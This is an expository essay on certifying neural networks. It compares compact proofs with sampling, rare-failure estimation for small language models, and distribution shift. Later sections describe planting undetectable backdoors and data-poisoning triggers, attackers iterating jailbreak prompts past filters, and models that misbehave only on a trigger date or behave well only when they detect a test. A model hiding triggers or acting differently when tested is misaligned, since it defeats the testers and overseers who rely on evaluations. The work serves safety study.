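Gross and colleagues also trained 151 networks on each of four larger versions of the task, 604 in all, and ran their proofs on them. The cubic proof took less than two minutes even for Max-of-20. It needs only about 16 times as much computation for Max-of-20 as for Max-of-4.

The table makes the same comparison for sequences of integers from 0 to 63. The last column assumes that the sample contains the expected number of errors for a network of average accuracy, rounded to a whole number.

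| Task | Mean accuracy | Cubic bound (certain) | FLOPs for the proof | Passes for the same FLOPs | Sampling bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-of-4 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 512 | 99.4% (no errors) |
| Max-of-5 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 2²⁶ | about 800 | 99.4% (1 error) |
| Max-of-10 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 2²⁸ | about 1,500 | 99.6% (2 errors) |
| Max-of-20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2²⁹ | about 1,400 | 99.1% (7 errors) |

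As sequences get longer, the proof's bound goes from 4.6 points below the true accuracy to about 11 points below it, while the sampling bound stays within about half a point. The proof also does worse with a larger vocabulary. For Max-of-10 with integers from 0 to 127, the cubic bound is 88.2%, and the proof takes eight times as much computation as with integers from 0 to 63.

The decline with length probably occurs because the cubic proof certifies a sequence only if every smaller integer in it passes a check, and longer sequences have more smaller integers. If 95% of the possible values pass, the proof certifies about 90% of sequences with two smaller integers but only about 40% of those with 18. The real failure rates must be below 5%, since the proof still certifies 88.4% of Max-of-20 sequences.

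The true accuracies in the last three rows are estimates from importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than the input distribution would and then weights the results to correct for it. So we know only from sampling that the proof's bound for Max-of-20 is about 11 points too low.

### Why shorter proofs are looser

A sub-cubic proof saves computation mostly by ignoring how parts of the network combine, so it must assume that small unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way.

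The clearest example is the table of attention scores, which is the product of four smaller matrices and is very close to rank one. In the copy that the researchers studied most closely, its first singular value is just over 7,440 and its second is just under 15.

A proof can replace the table with that one pattern, which is called a rank-one approximation, but it must also account for what the approximation leaves out. To keep the approximation accurate, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two patterns from each of the four matrices and handled them exactly. They then had to bound the product of the four leftover matrices, preferably without multiplying them.

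The largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product limits how much the leftovers can change the head's preference between two integers. Its true value is about 1.85. On the same scale, raising an integer by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftovers matter at most about as much as a quarter of a step between consecutive integers.

The table shows what different methods of bounding this number give. The last column converts each result into steps between integers.

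| How the program bounds the leftovers | Bound | Steps between integers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and read off the true value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three matrices, then bound the effect of the fourth | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Multiply all four and use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the effect of one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
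| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is quick to compute but gives a useless bound here, because the integers span only 63 steps. With a bound of 97, the program can prove that the head attends more to the larger of two integers only when they differ by at least 14.

The bounds in the lower rows are loose because they assume the worst case for how the matrices combine. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any list of numbers. Two matrices in a row can stretch a list by the full product of their largest singular values only if the list that the first stretches most comes out pointing exactly in the direction that the second stretches most. Two unrelated directions among lists of 32 numbers typically overlap by only about 0.18, where 1 is perfect alignment. But a proof that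 hasn't multiplied the matrices together has to allow for perfect alignment at each of the three places where one matrix meets the next.

How a proof handles the leftover matrices has a large effect on its accuracy bound. Averaged over all copies, proofs that multiply three of the matrices reach 67.5%, while proofs that take the matrices one at a time reach 31.6% for the same networks.

The entries of the leftover matrices look like random draws from a bell curve, with no visible pattern that would make them line up. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, even someone who fully understood the algorithm a network has learned would have no short, tight proof about it. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, as ARC's estimators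 do.

The same losses explain why proofs that rely on more understanding of the network have looser bounds overall. These proofs use that understanding to save computation and lose some accuracy as a result. Among proofs of the same type, though, better understanding tightens the bound.

### Group operations

Two later papers applied the same approach to networks that, unlike the Max-of-K ones, have a hidden layer of relus.

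Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form a group called S₅. Each network receives two of them and has to output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

The program receives the weights and an interpretation, which labels the role of each hidden unit. It first builds an idealised network that fits the interpretation exactly. This network is symmetric, so the right answer beats the best wrong answer by the same margin on every input, and a single pass is enough to find that margin. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones on each input. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must be right on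 that input. The bound still holds if a label is false, though it may be weaker.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but the mean bound was only 50.4% because the bound was about 0% for roughly half of them. The researchers examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit their interpretation. Among the 55% of networks that did fit it, the mean bound was 91.7%. They also turned other researchers' earlier explanation of the same kind of network into a proof, which gave a bound of 0% for every network.

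In 0.75 seconds, a tester could run the network on about a third of the inputs, or roughly 4,900. If these were chosen at random and the network got them all right, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.94%. Since the networks are almost perfectly accurate, sampling would give this bound for nearly all of them, including those for which the proof gives no useful bound.

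But the proof sometimes gives the higher bound. In general, a proof that takes as much computation as n passes gives a higher bound than an error-free sample of n inputs only if it leaves less than about 3/n of the inputs unproven. For these networks, that means at most 8 of the 14,400 inputs. The cubic proof of Max-of-4 would have to leave out less than 0.6% of sequences, but it leaves out 4.7%. In one network that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues use as an example, the program certified every input, which established 100% accuracy with certainty using about a third of the computation of enumeration. A sample of the same size could not do that.

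Proofs can beat sampling on average accuracy when the explanation fits the network almost exactly. This task's exact mathematical symmetry also helps, because it lets one pass replace all 14,400. Networks that classify photographs or write text have no obvious equivalent.

### Modular addition

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had found that, for a few frequencies k, these networks give each possible answer c a score roughly proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. Nobody had explained how the hidden layer of 512 ReLUs produced this function, so the only way to check the layer was to run it on every input.

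Yip and colleagues found that the hidden layer approximates an integral, for φ from −π to π:

∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

Each hidden unit has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The sum of the rectangles is close to the integral because the units' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

This lets us bound the layer's error without running the layer. Apart from a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, the curve has a slope of at most 2, so the error from one rectangle is at most twice the distance between the unit's angle and the points the rectangle covers, integrated over the rectangle's width. Adding these bounds over all the units takes one step per unit, and the total bounds the error for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c.

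For the four frequencies of the main network, the proven limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral. Trying every input showed that the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The researchers repeated the calculation on 150 more networks, and the explanation fitted about two thirds of them well enough to use. Where the approximation was good, the median limit was 40%, compared with 85% from a bound that ignores the explanation.

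These percentages measure the error in the hidden layer's output, so they can't be compared with the 95.3% for Max-of-4 or a confidence bound from a sample. The proven limits are 11 to 16 times the actual error because the proof adds up the rectangles' errors as if none of them cancelled. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded on one part of the curve and too sparse on the next, but the researchers do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

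## How rare a failure sampling can rule out

A few hundred random sequences usually give a higher bound on average accuracy than a proof that uses the same amount of computation. A rare failure is harder to bound by sampling, because the sample will probably not contain one.

A clean sample still says something. If the failure has probability p on each input, the chance that n independent inputs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. The exact binomial bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

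exp(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n samples contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 samples, that is about 3 in 10,000. At 99.9999% confidence, the bound rises to about 13.8/n. If the sample contains one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed (95% confidence) | Failures expected in a billion uses at that rate |
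|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 1 |

To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, a tester needs three billion samples without a failure. This is a weak assurance if the network will be used a billion times, because a network with that failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Showing that the chance of any failure in those billion uses is below 5% takes about 58 billion samples without a failure.

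Suppose one copy of the Max-of-4 network gets exactly one of its 16,777,216 sequences wrong. A random sample of 10,000 contains that sequence with probability 10,000/16,777,216, or about 0.06%. Otherwise the tester sees no errors and reports a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000, which is correct but would also be correct for a network with 5,000 wrong sequences. Random draws repeat sequences, so a 95% chance of drawing the failing one takes about 50 million draws. Checking every sequence once takes a third as many runs and is certain to find it.

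### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this limit long before anyone wanted to certify neural networks. The usual target for catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems is at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that no statistical method avoids the need for this much testing.

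They also considered running several separately written programs and taking a vote. If the programs fail independently, they will almost never all fail at once, as with the three conditions in ARC's example of a catastrophe. But confirming that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another T hours without failing is about t/(t + T). The program therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same formula, a network that has made no errors on 10,000 samples has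 about one chance in 100,000 of making none on the next billion inputs.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Since a self-driving fleet would probably cause some deaths, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

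### Sampling where failures are likely

A tester who has some idea of where the failures are can concentrate the samples there through importance sampling, the method Gross and colleagues used to estimate accuracy on longer sequences. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the input distribution and q(x) is its probability under the distribution the tester draws from, then

P(failure) = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) · F(x) ], with x drawn from q,

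where F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(x)/q(x) is the weight that corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a copy of Max-of-4 fails on 24 of the 2,401 sequences whose integers are all below 7, and on no others. Its failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so a uniform sample needs about 7 million sequences to include ten failures on average. If the tester draws only from the 2,401 sequences, 1,000 draws include about ten failures. The tester weights each draw by 2,401/16,777,216, or 0.00014, the fraction of all sequences that are in this subset. With ten failures, the estimate is 10/1,000 × 0.00014 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, with a typical error of about 30%.

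This works because the tester guessed the right region. If the network also failed on some sequences with larger integers, the estimate would miss those failures completely. Drawing half the sequences from the suspect region and half from the whole set would guard against that. No weight could then exceed 2, so after n clean draws the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 6/n, twice the bound from plain sampling. Importance sampling greatly reduces the draws needed to measure a failure that the tester knows how to find, but it doesn't help to rule out one that nobody suspects.

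### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting needs no advance guess about where the failures are. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close the network is to failing on each input, with failure at s(x) ≥ 0. For Max-of-4, the score could be the highest wrong answer's score minus the right answer's. The method then estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs, called particles, and compute s for each.
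2. Set a level that only the 100 highest-scoring particles reach. The estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 particles again.
4. Change each particle slightly at random, many times over, and reject any change that takes it below the level. The Metropolis–Hastings rule decides which of the other changes to accept, so that the particles come to resemble fresh random inputs from above the level.
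5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the fractions together.

If splitting takes nine levels and a tenth of the particles pass each one, the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 independent particles, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The nine variances add up to 0.081, so the relative error is √0.081, or about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision, while splitting takes about 800,000 if each particle makes 100 moves between levels.

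The 28% figure is idealised because copies of the same survivor are not independent until they have moved far enough apart. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes two practical difficulties with the method: estimating each conditional probability efficiently and choosing the levels.

Kahn and Harris described multilevel splitting in 1951, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They argued that when a network can fail, a verifier's yes-or-no answer is too little information because it doesn't show how often the network fails. They also thought that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below the tolerated level. Their version works with any network architecture, and the computation it needs grows in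 proportion to the computation needed to run the network once.

If the particles reach a failure, the tester has an input that proves the failure is possible. If the failure is impossible, the levels would keep rising indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. A reported zero means only that the final estimate would have been below the threshold. The true probability could be above the threshold, because the result is an estimate and not a confidence bound.

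Splitting relies on the score rising gradually towards the failure. If a network is wrong on one sequence but right by a wide margin on all similar ones, the particles will gather around near-ties elsewhere, and the estimate will leave out the failure.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Researchers can test such methods on failures whose probabilities they already know from a much larger sample. They then need a way to score the estimates, and squared error is a poor choice. Always guessing 0 has a squared error of p². The average of n random samples has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Guessing 0 is therefore better whenever

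p² < p(1 − p)/n, that is, n < (1 − p)/p ≈ 1/p.

If a network fails with probability 10⁻⁹, guessing that the probability is 0 gives a better estimate than sampling fewer than about a billion inputs, although the guess contains no information about the network.

Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/g − ln(p/g) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate g. It depends only on the ratio of p to g, so an estimate that is ten times too low gets the same loss whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The table compares several losses for a true probability of 10⁻⁷.

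| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error of natural logarithms | Shifted-power loss, symmetric setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | infinite | infinite | about 330 |
| 10⁻⁸ (ten times too low) | 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ (ten times too high) | 81 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

Squared error penalises the overestimate a hundred times as much as the underestimate, although the underestimate is the worse error in a safety test. Squared error of the logarithms penalises both equally, but when the estimator is uncertain, a misleading estimate can minimise its expected value. Suppose the evidence makes p equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The overall chance of a failure on the next input is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and reporting this estimate minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected squared error of the logarithms is lowest at 10⁻⁶, which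 is 50 times too small. Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting an honest estimate minimises its expected value.

The last column is a loss from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which is also proper:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = g,

multiplied by a factor that makes a tenfold error cost about the same at every p. The small shift ε keeps the penalty for guessing 0 finite. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error, which is even at 1.5 and tilts against underestimates above that. With no shift, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and α = 0 gives half the squared error.

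### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random English words, Spanish words and fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 rare target tokens. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times, so few that plain sampling would be unlikely to produce even one of these tokens.

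Two of the estimators use importance sampling. The simpler one, ITGIS, computes how much each possible input token tends to raise the target token's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often. It chooses the token at each position independently, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted its moves from an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts.

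Unlike those two methods, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) doesn't have to find inputs that produce the target token. It runs the model on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and, for each one, records the 512 numbers from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each record into two parts, one along a single direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. Sorting avoids the need to check them one at a time.

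If both parts contribute equally to the failure, QLD needs roughly 1/√p samples, or about 32,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. If only one part matters, recombining them doesn't help and QLD needs a billion. QLD also treats the two parts as independent, although its construction ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

On the four-layer model, the two importance sampling methods did best, with an average Itakura–Saito loss of 1.48 for MHIS and 1.92 for ITGIS, compared with 2.16 for QLD. The fourth estimator, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, got 2.48, hardly better than the 2.62 from always guessing the best constant. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the one-layer model, probably because smaller models depend less on combinations of tokens.

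These are large errors. An estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high has a loss of 1.48. The methods also had some help from the known answers. Many of the raw estimates were 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula whose three constants they fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone estimating a real failure would not have those probabilities.

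QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than the importance sampling methods, so its assumption of independence was the limit. Wu and Hilton still think methods of this kind are worth developing, because some failures are too hard to find by searching. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that misbehaves only when its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model might detect the inconsistencies and keep behaving normally.

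### Splitting inside the network

Webb and colleagues moved their particles through images, which can change by tiny amounts. Text changes a whole token at a time, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to the model's activations, the internal numbers just before the final scores. Its method, GA-AMLS, fits a probability distribution to the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, then moves 2,000 particles through that distribution towards the region where the target token gets the highest score.

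The paper reuses Wu and Hilton's models and target tokens but scores the estimates without the fitted correction. The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. Each column has its own scale, so only the order within a column matters.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, after correction | Symmetric loss, raw estimates | Loss that penalises underestimates more, raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
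| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The importance sampling methods drop from first to last because they often find no triggering input and return 0. GA-AMLS beats QLD under the symmetric loss, but QLD wins when the loss penalizes underestimates more, because QLD tends to overestimate. On the two-layer model the two methods nearly tie under the symmetric loss. The ranking there also depends on the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a relative error of about 48%.

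GA-AMLS relies on the shape of the fitted distribution far beyond the observed activations. A small test of this used 12 target tokens on inputs made of hexadecimal characters, the hardest of the eight input distributions. When the fitted distribution was a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution that the researchers chose. Both choices can look reasonable on ordinary activations, so a tester may not be able to tell from the available data which is right. The paper therefore presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

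The method also takes a lot of computation, about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per estimate by the paper's counts, or roughly 8 million ordinary runs of the two-layer model. One plain sample can be used for all 256 target tokens, but GA-AMLS has to start again for each, so estimating all 256 would take about half as much computation as the 4.3 billion runs that established the true probabilities. The saving is large only when estimating one or a few specific failures.

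### Forecasting from the largest risks seen

Because a language model's answers vary, a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Even if a small test produces no harmful answers, it may show that some queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest. The researchers use the highest of these to predict the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much bigger deployment.

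Jones and colleagues rely on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They transform each elicitation probability p into −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest values from the test, and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

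For instance, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Extrapolating in a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.002 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

The main experiments used queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve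 to all the queries. Because each forecast uses only ten points, it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

Measuring each elicitation probability can take many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the answers to recover the original model's probabilities. If a fraction r of queries have an elicitation probability above some threshold, the chance that n independent queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including one.

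Angell and colleagues estimate r from a test set and check the forecasts on other queries. If no test query is above the threshold, the estimate of r and the forecast are both 0, unless the tester assumes a shape for the tail, as Jones and colleagues do. The queries are less independent than the formula requires, because the 7,725 in the experiment are paraphrases of only 309.

Neither method gives a confidence bound on the worst query. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and simulate attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers.

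## Whether the inputs tested resemble the inputs met in use

Suppose someone uses the Max-of-4 network to find the highest of four dice. Only 6⁴ = 1,296 of the 16,777,216 possible sequences are dice rolls, so a uniform sample of 10,000 sequences contains fewer than one of them on average. The network's copying is also unreliable for integers below about 7. A bound on its accuracy over all sequences could therefore be true but nearly useless for this purpose.

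A tester who knew about the dice could run all 1,296 rolls. Testing becomes difficult when nobody knows in advance which inputs the network will receive, or when someone chooses them to make it fail.

### How much an error rate can grow

Write P(x) for the probability of input x under the tested distribution and Q(x) for its probability in use. Let E be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong, and let ε be the error rate under P. The error rate in use is then

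Σ Q(x) = Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) ≤ R · Σ P(x) = Rε,

where each sum runs over the inputs in E and R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) for any input. If an input can occur in use but never in the test, R is infinite and there is no limit.

The sample of 10,000 sequences with 8 errors showed, at 95% confidence, that a copy's error rate was at most 0.14%. If no sequence is more than 100 times as likely in use as it was in the test, the error rate in use is at most 14%. This would cover a user whose sequences are spread evenly over 1% of the possible ones, roughly the share whose integers are all below 20. The error rate reaches 14% only if every error falls in that 1%, and it stays at or below 0.14% if the errors are spread evenly over all sequences.

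For the dice, R is 16,777,216/1,296, or about 13,000, which puts the limit above 1,800%. With ε at 0.14%, the limit is useless once R exceeds about 700, because it passes 100%. If an adversary knows one failing sequence and sends it every time, R is 16,777,216 and the error rate is 100%. No practical sample guards against this, because ε would have to be smaller than the probability of a single sequence.

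The ratio also grows quickly with the length of the input. If a user's integers all come from the lower half of the range, each is twice as likely as in the test. R is then 2⁴ = 16 for Max-of-4 and 2²⁰, about a million, for Max-of-20. For texts of thousands of tokens, even a slight difference between two sources can make R so large that the bound is rarely usable for language models.

A different calculation works better when most inputs are familiar. If 95% of the inputs in use follow the tested distribution and the other 5% come from anywhere, the error rate is at most 0.95ε + 0.05, or about 5.1%. This bound holds even though R may be infinite, because the unfamiliar inputs can add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate.

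### What a certified set adds

The network makes no errors on the cubic proof's certified set, so for any distribution Q over the same inputs, its error rate is at most the probability that Q gives to inputs outside that set. This limit doesn't involve the tested distribution or R.

The table compares the two limits for a copy of Max-of-4 with average accuracy. The sampling column uses the sample with 8 errors, and the proof column uses the average bound of 95.3%, which leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified.

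| Sequences met in use | R | Limit on errors from the sample (95% confidence) | Limit on errors from the proof (certain) | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences, equally likely | 1 | 0.14% | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| Only the uncertified sequences, equally likely | 21 | 3.1% | 100% | 1.7% |
| One certified sequence, every time | 16,777,216 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One failing sequence, every time | 16,777,216 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

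For the distribution in the second row, the proof fails completely, although the network is right more than 98% of the time. The sample gives a useful limit there because the uncertified sequences make up nearly 5% of the total and R is only 21. In the third row, the proof is sufficient and the sample can't improve on it.

If we know only that R is at most 100, the sample still limits the error rate to 14%. The proof gives no limit, because the 4.7% of sequences it doesn't cover could make up all the inputs in use. The proof becomes more useful if the user can find out how often inputs fall outside the set it covers.

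Gross and colleagues suggest treating robustness as a choice of input distribution. Someone who can't predict the inputs a network will meet in use can pick a very broad distribution that covers the likely possibilities.

### Small changes to ordinary inputs

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and others described adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Later studies showed that these are widespread in classifiers, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Some of those studies explain them by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

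A network can be accurate on average and still have an error close to almost every input. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network is wrong whenever the sum of these numbers, divided by √3072, is greater than 3. The scaled sum is also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the network is wrong on about 0.13% of inputs, and its accuracy on a random sample would be near 99.87%. But adding 0.09 to all the numbers, which is less than a tenth of their standard deviation, raises the scaled sum by about 5, so the network is wrong on about 98% of the shifted inputs.

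A filter that blocks known bad inputs isn't enough when an attacker can make more of them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that attackers already get past filters on language models by repeatedly adjusting their jailbreak prompts.

### Triggers that no test finds

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the network on applications it has kept back, so the company can't easily lie about average accuracy. But the company could build in a trigger, such as a pattern in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the network approve any application. It could then sell the pattern to applicants.

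Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier. With a secret key, the trainer can change any input slightly and get whatever output they want. Someone without the key who can only run the network can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes that digital signatures are hard to forge, which much of internet security also relies on. Since ordinary inputs almost never contain a trigger, the altered network is as accurate as the original on the tested distribution, and drawing billions more samples wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

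A stronger result covers two specific ways of training simple networks. Even someone with all the weights and training data can't tell whether a network trained in one of these ways contains a trigger. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

The stronger result also makes robustness hard to certify. Suppose a training method produces networks with no adversarial examples, and a trainer can plant an undetectable trigger in them. Every input to an altered network then has an adversarial example nearby. An efficient verifier that never certifies a non-robust network must refuse to certify the altered ones, and since it can't tell the two kinds apart, it must also refuse to certify nearly all the robust ones.

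This argument covers a verifier that has only the finished network. An honest trainer might still supply a proof built up during training. The theorems also apply only to testers without enough computation to break the cryptography, so checking every sequence would still expose any trigger in a Max-of-4 network.

A client could instead provide the random numbers and ask for a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the method is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise. Training the delivered network a little further is also unreliable as a remedy, because signature-based triggers can survive it.

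The theorems show that a trainer could hide triggers, not that trainers do. Kaneko shows that data poisoning, a common way to plant triggers, can't hide them as securely. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples with chosen labels to the training data. Kaneko assumes that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers affects training only through these labels. A training procedure that gets the rule into the network has therefore learned it from examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

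Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a random key that made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

This is less reassuring for someone testing an unfamiliar network. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide them. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues.

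A test can also miss failures that nobody introduced deliberately. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a system might recognise features found only in tests and behave well only when they are present.

### Better tests

Testing on a wider range of inputs can answer much of this objection. Suppose the test distribution is an equal mixture of J distributions, one for each expected use. Every input is then at least 1/J times as likely in the test as in any of those uses, so R is at most J. If half the test sequences are dice rolls and half are uniform, and the sample again has 8 errors in 10,000, the error rate on dice rolls is at most 0.29%. The same limit holds for any mixture of the two uses. With ten uses, the limit for each would be 1.4%.

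Testing each use separately gives a tighter result but requires ten samples instead of one, though running them takes little compute for most networks. Recht and colleagues measured the drop in ImageNet accuracy by testing on new images, without needing a theory of how those differed from the old ones. But someone has to think of each use in advance, and an adversary can look for one that nobody considered.

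Testers can also search for failures. ARC describes a scheme in which one process adjusts the input distribution to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while another trains the model to make them less likely. The scheme must estimate how often catastrophes happen under each new distribution, and ARC hopes its mechanistic estimates can do this.

Finding a failure by searching proves that it exists, but finding none puts no bound on the probability of failure, because the searcher hasn't drawn the inputs at random from the distribution in use. Any efficient search has a negligible chance of finding a trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

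The remaining option is to monitor the network in use. Operators can log inputs, check a random sample of the answers and estimate the current error rate. If the inputs change, a new sample gives an estimate to replace the old bound. This works well when individual errors do little harm and the distribution changes slowly. It works badly when a single error could be disastrous or when an adversary sends only a few inputs, because the damage may be done before anyone checks the answers.

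### What a proof has to state in advance

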